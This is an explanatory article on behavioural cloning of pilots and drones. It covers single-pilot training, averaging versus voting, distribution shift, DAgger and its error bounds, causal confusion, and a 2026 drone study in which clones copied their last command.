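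People also change with practice. Groucho drove one road four times over two days, and his average speed rose from 65.9 to 71.9 mph. Less than an hour of driving changed how he drove so much that, on the similarity measure, his first run was closer to a run by another driver, Curly (0.57), than to his own fourth run (0.53).

Such changes in technique matter most when the pilots being copied are still learning, as in Anderson, Draper and Peterson (2000), *Behavioral Cloning of Student Pilots with Modular Neural Networks*. These changes may also have affected the 1992 data. The team put all 30 of a pilot's flights into one training set, so if the pilot's technique changed during those flights, the clone learned from both the old technique and the new one.

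## Why was each clone trained on one pilot, and what does averaging do?

Sammut's team trained three autopilots, each on one pilot's 30 flights, rather than one autopilot on all three pilots' recordings, which total about 90,000 events. They did this because, with so few flights, they did not expect a learning program to tell useful actions from noise if the data came from several people. They also wanted each autopilot to fly in one consistent way.

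The first reason is that noise is easier to identify in one pilot's data. Suppose the log shows the aircraft 50 feet too low and the stick level. If the pilot normally corrects height with the elevator, the failure to pull back is probably a lapse, and pruning ought to remove it. In pooled data, the level stick might just as well be the normal practice of a pilot who corrects height with the throttle. A program would need many examples to recognise it as part of a second method.

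Bain and Sammut describe separating the pilots' data as a way to simplify the learning task. They also call the throttle the preferred means of holding a steady altitude, although only one of the three pilots used it and the other two used the elevator. If the team had pooled the data and the clone had copied the most common action, it would probably have used the elevator.

Other experiments supported the decision. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995), Michie reports the conclusions of a review by Urbančič and Bratko that covered pole balancing, flight simulation, crane control and telephone line scheduling. In all four, the best clones were each trained on one person's examples. Michie gives no figures, and Bain and Sammut report no results for a clone trained on all three pilots, so their account doesn't show how much worse such a clone would have flown.

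### Did the clones copy an average flight?

The 1992 team cut the pilot's 30 flights into separate events, and C4.5 used the events to learn what the pilot did in each kind of state. The team did not average the flight paths, which would have meant lining the flights up in time and calculating a mean position for each moment. It is therefore wrong to say that each clone copied "a single averaged trajectory". The finished clone contained no path, and its route depended on the trees, the simulator's equations and the hand-written code that switched stages.

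The autopilot's smoothing routine did take averages, but only of one clone's recent output during a single flight. Suppose a tree switches from a stick position of 0 to 3.0, and the routine averages the last five values. The stick then moves to 0.6 on the first pass through the loop, 1.2 on the second, and so on up to 3.0 on the fifth.

An older remark about averaging concerns single decisions, not paths. In 1969 Chambers and Michie wrote, in a passage that Michie quotes, that the human's errors were "averaged out" when BOXES, the pole-balancing program, learned from a person. BOXES added up the person's decisions for each compartment of states and then always applied the one that the total favoured.

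*Technical Perspective*, a 2009 commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, likewise describes the 1992 clones as decision trees that learned from an expert's individual actions. It introduces later research on model helicopters, which did use several flights to work out one ideal path. A reader who confused the two projects could think the 1992 team had averaged trajectories.

### The mean action and the commonest action

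A learning program still has to settle disagreements in its data, and the result depends on how it measures error. Let *A* be the pilot's action in state *s*, which may vary from one occasion to the next, and let *a* be the one action the clone will give in that state. Many programs choose *a* to make the expected squared error as small as possible. That error splits into two parts:

*E[(A − a)² | s] = Var(A | s) + (E[A | s] − a)²*

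The first part is the variance of the pilot's actions in that state, which does not depend on *a*. The second part is zero when *a* equals *E[A | s]*, the average of the pilot's actions in state *s*. A regression tree or neural network that minimises squared error is therefore fitted to the pilot's average action in each state.

C4.5 predicts the most common label among the training examples that reach each end point of the tree. This minimises the chance of error, because the chance that label *a* is wrong in state *s* is *1 − P(A = a | s)*. Suppose that in five similar states a pilot set the elevator to 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3. The mean is 1.2, a setting the pilot never used. The most common setting is 0, but predicting it ignores the two examples where the pilot chose 3.

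If the data come from several pilots, the mean becomes

*E[A | s] = Σₖ P(k | s) E[A | s, k]*

where *P(k | s)* is the share of the records in state *s* that came from pilot *k*. A pilot with 300 records in some state therefore counts three times as much as a pilot with 100, whichever of them flies better. In a vote, the first pilot simply wins if the two disagree and each is consistent. The 1992 simulator made a record only when a pilot changed a control, so in pooled data a pilot who fidgeted with the stick would have had more influence than a calm one.

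### Two good corrections that combine badly

An invented example shows how these rules work for the throttle and elevator pilots. An aircraft is climbing at 10 feet per second when it should be level. Suppose the change in climb rate, in feet per second, is 0.5 times the change in thrust, in percentage points, plus 5 times the change in pitch, in degrees. Pilot A levels the aircraft by cutting the thrust by 20 points and leaving the pitch alone. Pilot B levels it by lowering the nose by 2° and leaving the thrust alone.

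| Correction | Thrust change | Pitch change | Effect on climb (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Pilot B | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Mean of A and B | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| B's thrust with A's pitch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's thrust with B's pitch | −20 | −2 | −20 |

The mean correction works, although neither pilot ever flew that way. It would also work if the pilots contributed unequal amounts of data. If a share *w* of the records comes from pilot A, the mean correction is a thrust change of *−20w* and a pitch change of *−2(1 − w)*. Its effect is *−10w − 10(1 − w)*, which is −10 for any *w*. The two methods can be mixed in any proportion because their effects add.

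Choosing the most common action is riskier, because C4.5 grew a separate tree for each control. The thrust and elevator trees use different tests, so each groups this state with different neighbours. The two trees may therefore copy different pilots, and the combination can be wrong even though both pilots are competent. If pilot B's records are the majority in the thrust tree's group and pilot A's are the majority in the elevator tree's, the clone does nothing and the aircraft keeps climbing. If the majorities are reversed, the clone makes both corrections at once, and the aircraft starts to sink at 10 feet per second.

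The 1992 method offered some protection, because each tree could use the settings of the other controls as inputs. An elevator tree might learn not to move the stick when the thrust was already low. But this doesn't help at the start of a correction, before either control has moved. Training on one pilot is more reliable, because both trees then learn from someone who makes only one of the two corrections.

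The same numbers show what the team meant by noise. Suppose each pilot's pitch changes scatter around the usual value with a standard deviation of 0.5°, which is a variance of 0.25. With equal amounts of data from the two, the gap between their habits adds a variance of 1, for a total of 1.25. In general, if *K* stands for the pilot,

*Var(A | s) = E[Var(A | s, K) | s] + Var(E[A | s, K] | s)*

The first term is the scatter within each pilot's actions, and the second is the difference between the pilots' habits. If the data don't identify the pilot, a program can measure only the total. In this example, four-fifths of the apparent noise comes from the difference in habits.

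### When the mean is the wrong answer

Averaging two good actions fails when the actions between them are bad. Suppose a mast stands directly ahead, and one pilot turns 20° left to avoid it while another turns 20° right. With equal amounts of data from each pilot, the mean action is to fly straight into the mast. A decision tree that picks the most common action turns to one side and has a good chance of getting past. But if the two turns are almost equally common in the data, the most common action may be a left turn at one distance from the mast and a right turn slightly closer, so the aircraft weaves in front of it.

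A blog post from February 2026, *Behavioral Cloning Breaks in Predictable Ways (and What Helps)*, shows this with a simulated point moving across a plane. Some of the expert demonstrations take a high route and others a low one. A small neural network trained on squared error first steers the point between the two routes, where no expert went, and only later drifts towards one of them. A larger network sometimes stays with one route for longer, but its behaviour is still inconsistent from run to run. According to the post, the network's random starting values noticeably change the results, so the plots are best taken as an illustration. The underlying cause is squared error, which has the same minimum however large the network is.

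Training on one pilot reduces the problem but does not remove it. If that pilot sometimes passes the mast on the left and sometimes on the right, the data still conflict, and a program that can give only one action per state has to resolve the conflict.

### Why averaging helps with mistakes

Averaging works much better on random errors. Suppose a pilot intends the same elevator movement whenever a certain state occurs, but misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of *σ*. The mean of *n* independent examples misses by about *σ/√n*. If *σ* is 1°, the mean of 25 examples misses by about 0.2°.

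A majority vote has a similar effect. Suppose a person pushes a cart the right way four times out of five, with the mistakes falling at random. A program that copies the majority of 25 such pushes in each situation will be wrong in about one situation in 2,700. With only five pushes per situation, it will be wrong in about one in 17.

Chambers and Michie argued in 1969 that a machine taught by a person could do better than its teacher. A person's decisions vary even in the same situation, and one false step can end a run. BOXES applied the decision the person favoured in each situation every time, so it could perform well after learning from fairly poor human play.

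Neither the mean nor the vote removes a mistake that the pilot makes consistently. If a pilot always starts to level off too late, all the examples of levelling off show the same late start, and the clone will start too late as well.

### How strong is the evidence for the clean-up effect?

Bain and Sammut attribute the clean-up effect, in which a clone flies more smoothly than its pilot, to pruning, which appears to remove random error.

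The 1992 evidence that the clone flew more smoothly than its pilot was weak, because the team printed only one pair of flight profiles and gave no figure for smoothness. It is also uncertain whether pruning was the cause, because the smoothing routine would have made the clone move the stick more gently than the pilot even if it had learned all the pilot's lapses. Flying the same clone with and without the routine would have shown how much of the smoothness came from pruning.

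Later flight experiments provide better evidence. Michie and Camacho reported that autopilots controlled a simulated F-16 fighter more tightly than the person who had supplied the data. Camacho and Brazdil (2001) then measured the effect in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*. One of the two researchers flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, using only the instruments, with a different target altitude, bank angle and final heading for each turn. The simulator recorded the aircraft ten times a second, which gave about 481,000 samples. They used half of the turns for training and half for testing.

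They built one clone with C4.5 and another with CART, a tree-growing program that can predict numbers as well as labels. The table shows the average distance from the target values on the test turns.

| | Altitude (ft) | Climb rate (ft/min) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| C4.5 clone | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| CART clone | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The C4.5 clone completed all 90 turns without a crash. It kept the climb rate and bank angle steadier than the pilot did, but strayed further from the right altitude. The CART clone beat the pilot on all three measures. These results are clear for one pilot and one manoeuvre, but they don't show that Sammut's 1992 clones had the same advantage. Sammut's clones learned a control setting for each state, whereas Camacho and Brazdil's worked from the target values and learned how to correct deviations from them.

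The effect is also less dependable than early accounts suggest. Michie reports that Urbančič and Bratko had found it in all four of the domains they reviewed, but Bratko wrote in 1997 only that researchers had "occasionally observed" it in each domain.

*Teaching UAVs to Race* (2017) later compared neural networks trained on racing-drone pilots of different ability in a simulator. Each network took on its own pilot's style and level of skill, but the better the pilot, the further the network fell short of that pilot's performance. The network trained on the expert flew a less smooth and less centred path than the expert.

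Both results make sense if copying removes some of the pilot's random errors but adds new ones, because the learning program never reproduces the pilot's policy exactly. A careless pilot makes many random errors, so the clone can fly better than the pilot. An expert makes so few that the errors added by copying may outweigh the improvement.

Removing variation can even make a clone fail at its task. Michie describes a version of pole balancing in which the player scores mainly by moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A clone trained on an expert's performances kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, and balanced the pole more accurately, but it scored badly. The expert's small errors, and the pushes that corrected them, had been carrying the cart across the middle. The clone's training data didn't indicate that crossings mattered, and because the clone made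 fewer errors, it crossed less often.

### What does it cost to learn from one person?

The most obvious drawback of training on one pilot is that it discards data: two-thirds of the recordings, if three pilots made equal numbers of flights. If all three flew in the same way, the random error in each average would be about 1.7 times larger (the square root of three) than with the pooled data. This hardly matters in common situations, since a pilot's 30 flights contain plenty of examples, but it matters more in rare ones. If the three pilots recovered from a steep bank six times between them, one pilot's data might contain two recoveries, and pruning could easily remove both.

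One pilot also visits a narrower range of states than several pilots would. Someone who always stays within 50 feet of the right height never shows a clone how to correct an error of 200 feet. A less careful pilot would supply such examples, but might use the other method of correction.

The choice of pilot also matters more with only one pilot, because no one else's flights offset that person's habits. The drone networks picked up their pilots' weaknesses along with their style. An experimenter who uses one pilot should pick a good one, and can't assume that pruning will make up for a poor choice.

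Researchers still accept these drawbacks when they want to reproduce one expert's technique. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes clones of a Brazilian Air Force pilot who flew a pop-up attack in an F-16 simulator. In this manoeuvre the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives at a target on the ground. The pilot flew it 30 times, the same number of flights as each pilot in 1992, always from the same starting point. After trimming, each recording had 39 frames, for a total of 1,170. Repeating the attack from one starting point gives a program a good chance of separating the pilot's intention from random error, but little information about how to fly the attack from anywhere else.

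Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, made the opposite choice and recruited 25 amateurs, from complete beginners to flight simulator enthusiasts, because they worried that data from one or two people would be biased. The volunteers flew three aerobatic manoeuvres in Microsoft Flight Simulator X. The Immelmann is an upward half loop followed by a half roll, which leaves the aircraft level and facing the other way. The Split-S is a half roll followed by a downward half loop. The Half Cuban Eight is five-eighths of a loop, a half roll on the way down and a final pull to level flight.

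The researchers scored every attempt on features such as the roundness of the loop and the change in heading. They trained separate neural networks on all the attempts, the best 90 per cent, the best 75 per cent and the best 60 per cent, and tested each network on five flights. For the Immelmann, the 75 per cent network performed best, and the 60 per cent network did worse because it had fewer than 100 examples. For the Split-S, the 90 per cent network performed best, and four of its five flights scored as well as the best quarter of the human attempts.

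In the Half Cuban Eight, the network trained on the best 60 per cent scored highest, but it started the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots. The volunteers had been told that 140 knots was enough, and the aircraft's top speed was only 240. The researchers therefore preferred the 75 per cent version. A filter meant to remove bad flying can also narrow the range of states in which a clone works, just as training on one pilot can.

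These networks show that pooling does not always ruin a clone, at least for manoeuvres with a closely defined shape. The volunteers all flew at full throttle and did not need the rudder, so they had fewer ways to differ than the 1992 pilots had in level flight. The networks also received the last 15 observations instead of a single state, which may have helped them to continue a manoeuvre in the way it had begun. Freitas and colleagues had little choice but to pool, because they collected about 160 examples of each manoeuvre, or roughly six per volunteer, too few to build a separate clone for each person. Sammut's team had 30 flights from each pilot, which was enough to build a separate clone for each.

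## Why did the clones fail outside the flights they had learned from?

A clone trained on 30 flights round one circuit could fly that circuit, but this is an easy test because the aircraft passes through much the same states as it did under the pilot. Bain and Sammut describe such clones as brittle. A different starting point or a disturbance could take the aircraft into a state unlike any in the recordings, and the clone might then fail completely.

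The clones failed outside those flights largely because recordings of a competent pilot contain few examples of getting out of trouble, and because a learning program can treat an effect of the pilot's action as its cause.

### The 1995 correction

In 1994 Michie and Camacho reported that their F-16 autopilot, which combined 72 learned behaviours, flew with tighter control than the pilot it had learned from. In 1995 they published a correction in *AI Magazine* (vol. 16, no. 2, p. 92), calling their report potentially misleading because it had understated the clone's lack of robustness. Urbančič and Bratko found a similar weakness in their clones of crane operators.

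The correction and the claim of tighter control can both be true. A clone can stay within 20 feet of the right height on its usual course and still lose control after a gust drops it by 200 feet. Measuring how steadily it flies the usual course doesn't show how it would cope with the gust.

By 1997 Bratko had reviewed cloning work on pole balancing, two kinds of aircraft, cranes and a machine tool that cuts metal with electric sparks, and he considered fragility typical of cloning in general. He found that even with good recordings, the learning program did not reliably produce a working clone, and those that did work usually performed badly when the task changed.

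Unreliable learning and fragile clones need different remedies. If the learning program is unreliable, an experimenter can build many clones, test them all in the simulator and keep the best, which is roughly what the 1992 team did when they tried heavier and heavier pruning. Such selection does not make a clone more robust, because every candidate flies the same test and the winner may be good only at that test.

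Camacho and Brazdil blamed the form of the early clones, which were trees that gave a control setting for each range of states. Such a tree can only work if it contains a suitable setting for every range the aircraft might enter. They doubted that people control complex machines in this way. A pilot who is too low makes a rough correction, watches the effect and corrects again, which works even at heights the pilot has never practised. Camacho's later clones imitated this process and were much more robust.

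### Why a good pilot can be a poor teacher

Sammut and colleagues had already noticed part of the cause in 1992. They remarked that good pilots are poorly suited to training clones, because they rarely get into difficulty and so leave few examples of how to get out of it.

A skilled pilot can keep an aircraft within a narrow range of states. In all 90 F-16 turns that Camacho and Brazdil recorded, the pilot stayed within 100 feet of the target height, 3° of the target bank angle and 1,000 feet per minute of the target climb rate. A program that learned a control setting for each state from those flights would have had no example of what to do 300 feet below the target height.

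A decision tree still gives an answer in such a state. Suppose that a pilot never strays more than 50 feet from the right height, and that the program learns this elevator rule:

```
Is the aircraft more than 20 feet too low?
    no:   keep the stick level
    yes:  pull back gently
```

The rule suits an aircraft that is 40 feet too low. When the aircraft is 300 feet too low and descending fast, the tree still gives the same gentle pull, because nothing in the training data led C4.5 to add another test. The tree also gives no sign that the aircraft is outside the range of that data. A neural network's output can keep changing beyond the range of its training data, but there are no examples there to check whether it changes in the right direction.

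To supply the missing examples for ALVINN, his van-steering network, Pomerleau shifted and rotated the camera images by computer so that the van appeared to be off course, then calculated the steering needed to bring it back. If he had asked drivers to swerve on purpose, the network would also have learned to swerve. His method worked because the geometry of the road made the right steering easy to calculate. In flight, the right correction is harder to calculate because it depends on speed, height, bank and several other quantities at once.

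Turbulence offers another way to get examples of recovery. In a 1994 thesis at the University of New South Wales, *The Effect of Disturbances in Behavioural Cloning*, D. Arentz trained clones on flights through turbulence and found them sturdier. The simulator used in 1992 had no wind, so its pilots were mostly correcting their own errors. A gust pushes the aircraft into a state the pilot would have avoided, and the log then records the correction. Because the pilot does not have to fly badly to reach that state, the training data gain unusual states without bad actions.

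Bain and Sammut accept that training in gusts helps, but only to some extent. A clone trained in gusts that move the aircraft by up to 150 feet has no example of recovering from a displacement of 500 feet. They also point out that a clone does not represent how its actions achieve a goal, so it cannot work out a new response when the recorded ones do not fit.

### How small errors build up

A clone's mistakes affect the situations it has to handle next, unlike the mistakes of a program that labels photographs. If the clone pulls back on the stick slightly too hard, the nose ends up higher than the pilot would have put it, and the clone has to choose its next action from there. That state is a little less like those in the flights it learned from, so another mistake is more likely.

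Distribution shift is the name for the resulting difference between the states in the training data and the states the clone meets when it is in control. Let *d_E* be the distribution of states when the expert flies, and *d_C* the distribution when the clone flies. Training keeps down the error rate

*ε = P(clone's action ≠ expert's action), for states drawn from d_E*

but the success of the flight depends on the clone's actions in states drawn from *d_C*. A low *ε* does not guarantee a low error rate there. Collecting more ordinary flights reduces *ε* but adds few of the states that only the clone would reach. A more powerful learning program has the same limitation. *Behavioral Cloning Breaks in Predictable Ways (and What Helps)* reports that deeper neural networks fitted the demonstrations better without fully solving the problem.

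Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this could get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a flight lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1, if it is as bad as possible. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the clone somewhere it cannot recover from, and every remaining step costs 1. A mistake at step *t* therefore costs at most *T − t + 1*. If *ε_t* is the chance of a mistake at step *t* while the clone is still on the expert's course, the expected extra cost is at most

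*Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε*

where *ε* is the average of the *ε_t*. The square appears because a longer flight gives the clone more chances to make its first mistake and also leaves more steps to spoil afterwards.

If a flight lasts 1,000 steps and the clone is wrong once in 10,000 steps, *ε* is 0.0001. The bound on the average loss per flight is then 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 steps, or a tenth of the flight. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, about nine flights in ten contain no mistake. The tenth goes wrong at a random moment and loses about 500 steps on average, so the average loss over all flights is about 50 steps. It would reach 100 only if all the risk fell on the first step.

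The bound rises quickly with the error rate. At one mistake in 1,000 steps it reaches 1,000 wrong steps, which is the whole flight, and at higher rates it is useless because it exceeds the length of the flight. The 1992 clones very probably disagreed with their pilots more often than once in 1,000 steps, yet they landed. Most disagreements in flying are harmless. An aircraft that pitches up by an extra degree can usually be brought level a moment later. The bound covers the worst case, in which the first mistake ruins everything after it, so a real clone may do far better.

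### Asking the expert about the clone's flights

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a method that collects training data from the states the clone actually reaches. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Applied to a pilot, it would work like this:

1. The pilot flies, and a learning program trains a clone on the recordings.
2. The clone flies, and the computer records the states it passes through.
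3. The pilot says what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. The program adds these examples to the old ones and trains a new clone.
5. The new clone flies, and the process repeats.

If the first clone tends to drift too high after take-off, the second round of data will contain many states in which the aircraft is too high, each labelled with the pilot's correction. The pilot can now show how to fix the clone's mistakes without having to make them first.

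The corresponding bound for DAgger grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T²*. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a course page on imitation learning, gives the two bounds as the standard comparison between cloning and DAgger. With the same numbers as before, *Tε* is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, or one wrong step in every ten flights.

This comparison favours DAgger because the figure of 0.1 leaves out a small term and assumes that *u* is 1. The fuller bound is *uTε* plus a term that shrinks with more rounds of training, where *u* is the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert needs 20 bad steps to correct a mistake, the bound is 2. If the mistake crashes the aircraft at the start of the flight, the expert cannot recover, so *u* is 1,000 and the bound is back at 100.

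The two error rates are also measured on different states. For ordinary cloning, *ε* is the error rate on the expert's states, which are orderly and similar to one another, while for DAgger it is the error rate on the states that successive clones have reached, which are more varied and often harder to judge. A program that achieves 0.0001 on the expert's states may do much worse on the clones' states.

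People also find the labelling difficult. Robohub's *DART noise injection for robust imitation learning* describes supervisors who had to go back over a robot's actions and move a marker on a screen to show what it should have done, which most found very hard. They had to imagine the effect of each movement, whereas someone controlling a robot directly sees the effect and adjusts the movement as they go.

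The objection is stronger for pilots. Michie turned to recordings because people with a real-time skill could not say what they did, and DAgger requires asking them again. A pilot would have to look at a frozen instrument panel, with the aircraft banked at 20° and descending, and report a stick movement that is normally a reflex. The answer could easily differ from what the pilot would do in the air.

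The Robohub article describes an alternative called DART, in which the computer adds random errors to the person's commands while the person is in control, and records how the person responds. This is similar to Arentz's turbulence, except that DART adjusts the errors to resemble those a trained clone is likely to make. The person still acts normally and sees the result of each correction.

Another solution is to replace the human expert with a program after the recordings are made. Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, had only a limited number of demonstrations by real pilots. They extracted how fast the aircraft rolled, pitched and yawed at each moment, and had a conventional controller reproduce those motions in an F-16 simulator. They repeated the manoeuvres at different speeds and heights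 to produce 56 simulated flights with 705 samples each. Their clones learned from these flights with a version of DAgger that selects which new examples to use.

Sever and colleagues also cite a project that used DAgger to train a network to fly a simulated aircraft round a square course, a task similar to the 1992 circuit. Such results are easier to get when a program supplies the labels, because labelling thousands of states would tire a human pilot. But a controller that reproduces a pilot's motions in new conditions only estimates what the pilot would have done there.

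### Do longer flights always make it worse?

For more than a decade, many researchers took the gap between *T²* and *T* as a reason to prefer DAgger. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that ordinary cloning can often do better than the older bound suggests.

Their argument depends on how the clone learns. The program must minimise the logarithmic loss, which is *−log p*, where *p* is the probability the clone gave to the action the expert took. This loss adds up neatly over a flight, so keeping it low controls the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in the whole flight. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the clone's expected shortfall after *n* demonstrations is at most about

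*R log|Π| / n*

where *R* is the largest total reward a flight can earn and *|Π|* is the number of policies the program can choose from. The length of the flight does not appear separately.

The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the flight's length, because a longer demonstration also contains more examples. If the same policy applies at every step, a flight of 10,000 steps gives the program ten times as much evidence about it as a flight of 1,000. Suppose that 30 demonstrations bring the chance of any mistake during a flight down to 0.1 at either length. The error rate per step, *ε*, is then 0.0001 for the shorter flight and 0.00001 for the longer one. Because *ε* falls as the data grow, the older bound rises from 100 to 1,000, in proportion to the flight's length rather than its square.

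If the only reward is 1 for a safe landing, *R* is 1 and the expected loss does not depend on the length of the flight. If every step earns up to 1, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows in proportion to *T*, as it does for DAgger. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert for more labels cannot improve on this in the worst case. DAgger can still help with some problems, especially those where an expert can recover quickly from mistakes.

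The expert's policy has to be one of those the program can choose. The 1992 clones did not meet this condition, because their pilots steered by scenery that was missing from the data and had aims and habits that the log did not record. If the clone learns a separate policy for each stage, each policy gets only its own part of the data, and the clone loses some of the advantage of a longer flight.

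The proof also counts a clone's action as right only if it matches the expert's exactly. A clone can do this when it chooses between "left" and "right", or among C4.5's named intervals, but if it outputs a number for a stick that can take any position, it will almost always be slightly off.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved that in some tasks with continuous actions, the ratio of a clone's error in use to its error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the expert acts smoothly and consistently and the system naturally recovers from small disturbances.

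A simple calculation gives an idea of the danger. Let *x_t* be the aircraft's distance from the expert's path after *t* steps, and suppose

*x_{t+1} = a x_t + e*

where *e* is a small new error at each step and *a* shows how much of the old error remains. Let *e* be 0.01 feet. If *a* is 0.99, the errors fade and the aircraft settles about 1 foot from the path. If *a* is 1.01, they grow, and the formula gives a distance of about 21,000 feet after 1,000 steps. A real aircraft would have crashed long before then.

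The value of *a* depends partly on how the pilot or clone reacts when off the path. An expert who never leaves the path doesn't show this reaction, so two clones can match the demonstrations equally well while one has an *a* of 0.99 and the other 1.01. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that, for some tasks, no program that learns a simple, smooth policy from the demonstrations alone can reliably choose the safe one.

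Their result does not rule out success for clones that use past states, switch abruptly between actions, or choose actions at random in ways that depend heavily on the state. Several current robot-learning methods have some of these features. The result also does not apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path, which gives a theoretical reason for what Arentz had found in turbulence thirty years earlier.

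### Confusing cause and effect

A clone can also fail because it has learned a wrong rule from states that were common in its training flights. One of the 1992 thrust trees contained a rule that set full thrust when the airspeed exceeded 127 knots. The rule reverses cause and effect, since the aircraft was flying fast because the pilot had opened the throttle.

The way the simulator logged flights made this mistake likely. Suppose a pilot opens the throttle fully at 100 knots and leaves it open while the speed rises to 140. Each time the pilot moves the stick, the simulator logs another event that includes the thrust setting. If the pilot moves the stick three times below 127 knots and 20 times above it, most of the examples of full thrust are recorded at airspeeds above 127 knots. The one-second delay between state and action does not remove the problem, because the throttle has usually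 been open much longer than a second.

The rule describes the recordings quite accurately, but it is dangerous to fly by. It applies full thrust when the aircraft is at 130 knots, making it accelerate further, but not when the aircraft is at 120 knots and needs more speed. A pilot trying to hold a steady speed would do the opposite.

The team repaired the tree by pruning it heavily, which works if the tree predicts almost as well without the misleading question. For example, if a pilot used full thrust for nearly all of a climb, a tree that always predicted "full thrust" would be almost as accurate as one that also used the airspeed. But pruning doesn't separate causes from effects, so if the misleading question is the best predictor in the data, pruning will keep it and remove others.

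The pilot's previous action is often the most tempting predictor of this kind. In Camacho and Brazdil's F-16 recordings, the pilot left a control alone in 36 samples for every one in which the pilot changed it. A rule that always repeated the previous setting would be right 97 per cent of the time but would never make a correction. Camacho and Brazdil avoided this by training part of the clone to decide whether to act, using data with equal numbers of changes and non-changes.

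Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the general problem its current name in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see both the road and the dashboard, a program can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the driver's behaviour almost perfectly, because the light stays on as long as the driver brakes. When the program drives, the light comes on only if the program brakes, so it may fail to stop for a pedestrian. Hiding the dashboard forces the program to learn from the road, and it drives better despite having less information.

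De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the clones' input. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a number. Clones that saw the number often played worse than clones that didn't, even though it made the expert's next action easier to predict.

To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with different combinations of inputs, and then had the program find out which combination was right. It could do this by asking an expert about selected states or by playing the game and comparing scores. The program could not identify the right combination from the original recordings alone, because the expert's braking and the light always appeared together in them.

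More examples can fix a shortage of recovery data, but they do not necessarily fix causal confusion. If a clone has never seen an aircraft 300 feet too low, a pilot flying in turbulence might provide the data it needs. But a driving clone whose input includes the brake light can learn the wrong rule even from a million examples of correct braking.

### A drone that copied its own last command

*Aero-VPA*, a study from November 2026, shows that this can make a modern clone fail completely. Lee (2026) trained neural networks to fly a small simulated drone through forests to a series of waypoints. The expert they copied was a planning program that knew the position of every tree, so a human pilot's inconsistencies did not affect the results. Each network received colour and distance measurements from a forward camera, the drone's velocity, and the last command the network had sent.

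Lee recorded about 5.5 million frames of the planner's flights. On frames outside the training set, the network's speed command typically differed from the planner's by only 0.02 metres per second. The clone then attempted 60 missions and completed none. It crashed in 31 and ran out of time in the other 29.

To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from a different moment. Swapping the camera image changed the network's command by a median of only 0.01 metres per second, and swapping the goal had equally little effect. Swapping the last command changed it by 0.85. The network was mostly repeating its last command and hardly using the camera.

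During the planner's flights, copying the last command was an excellent prediction, since each command was usually within about 0.02 metres per second of the one before. In the clone's own flights, the last command was the one the clone had just sent. If it was slightly wrong, the clone repeated the error and nothing corrected it. Lee's check on 5,000 unseen frames of the planner's flights did not reveal this problem, because on those frames a copied command was usually very close to the right one.

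When Lee hid the last command, the new clone copied the drone's measured velocity instead, which is almost the same information, and again completed none of the 60 missions. Lee later hid both from a clone that was also trained on DAgger data. That network began to use the camera and the goal, but it imitated the planner much less accurately. It also still received some information about the last command indirectly, through another part of the system that predicted what the drone would see next.

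DAgger produced the first successes. The planner labelled the states that the clone reached, and it took over when the drone was in danger. Each round added 201 supervised flights, and Lee then tested the new clones without supervision.

| Training | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Planner's flights only | 0 of 60 |
| With one round of DAgger | 38 of 180 |
| With two rounds | 23 of 180 |
| With three rounds (four versions) | 20 to 28 of 180 |

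The first round of DAgger clearly improved the clone, which completed 12 of the 60 missions that both versions flew, while the original completed none. The later decline is less certain, because Lee trained each version only once and another run might have given different results. Still, none of the five later clones did better than the first DAgger clone, although they had more data.

The measurements also show how large the distribution shift was. In the states that the first DAgger clone reached, its commands typically differed from the planner's by about 0.5 metres per second, and in about a quarter of the frames they pointed more than 45° away from the planner's. The original clone did equally badly in those states, with an error some 25 times larger than on the planner's own flights, where it had seemed almost perfect.

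Some of these states may have been impossible to learn from. On its own flights, the planner moved in a direction the camera could not see properly in only 3.7 per cent of frames. In the states that the DAgger clone had reached, the direction the planner recommended was out of view, or had no valid distance reading, in 34 per cent. The planner could give a correct answer because it had a map of the forest, but without that map the network could not reliably work out the same answer from what it could see in many of these frames.

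The largest improvement came from adding a safety program that did not learn. It stored the distances the camera had measured over the last 15 seconds, changed commands that would have brought the drone too close to an obstacle, and backed the drone away when necessary. With this program, the first DAgger clone completed 52 per cent of its missions instead of 21 per cent, and its crash rate fell from 72 to 22 per cent. The share of missions in which the clone ran out of time rose from 3 to 23 per cent, since a drone that avoids a tree may still fail to find its way round it.

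## Did learning the pilot's goals make the clones more robust?

Learning goals seems to have made clones more robust. Some goal-based clones flew through turbulence and along routes their pilots had never flown. But people still supplied many of the goals by hand, and most comparisons with the older clones are loose, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

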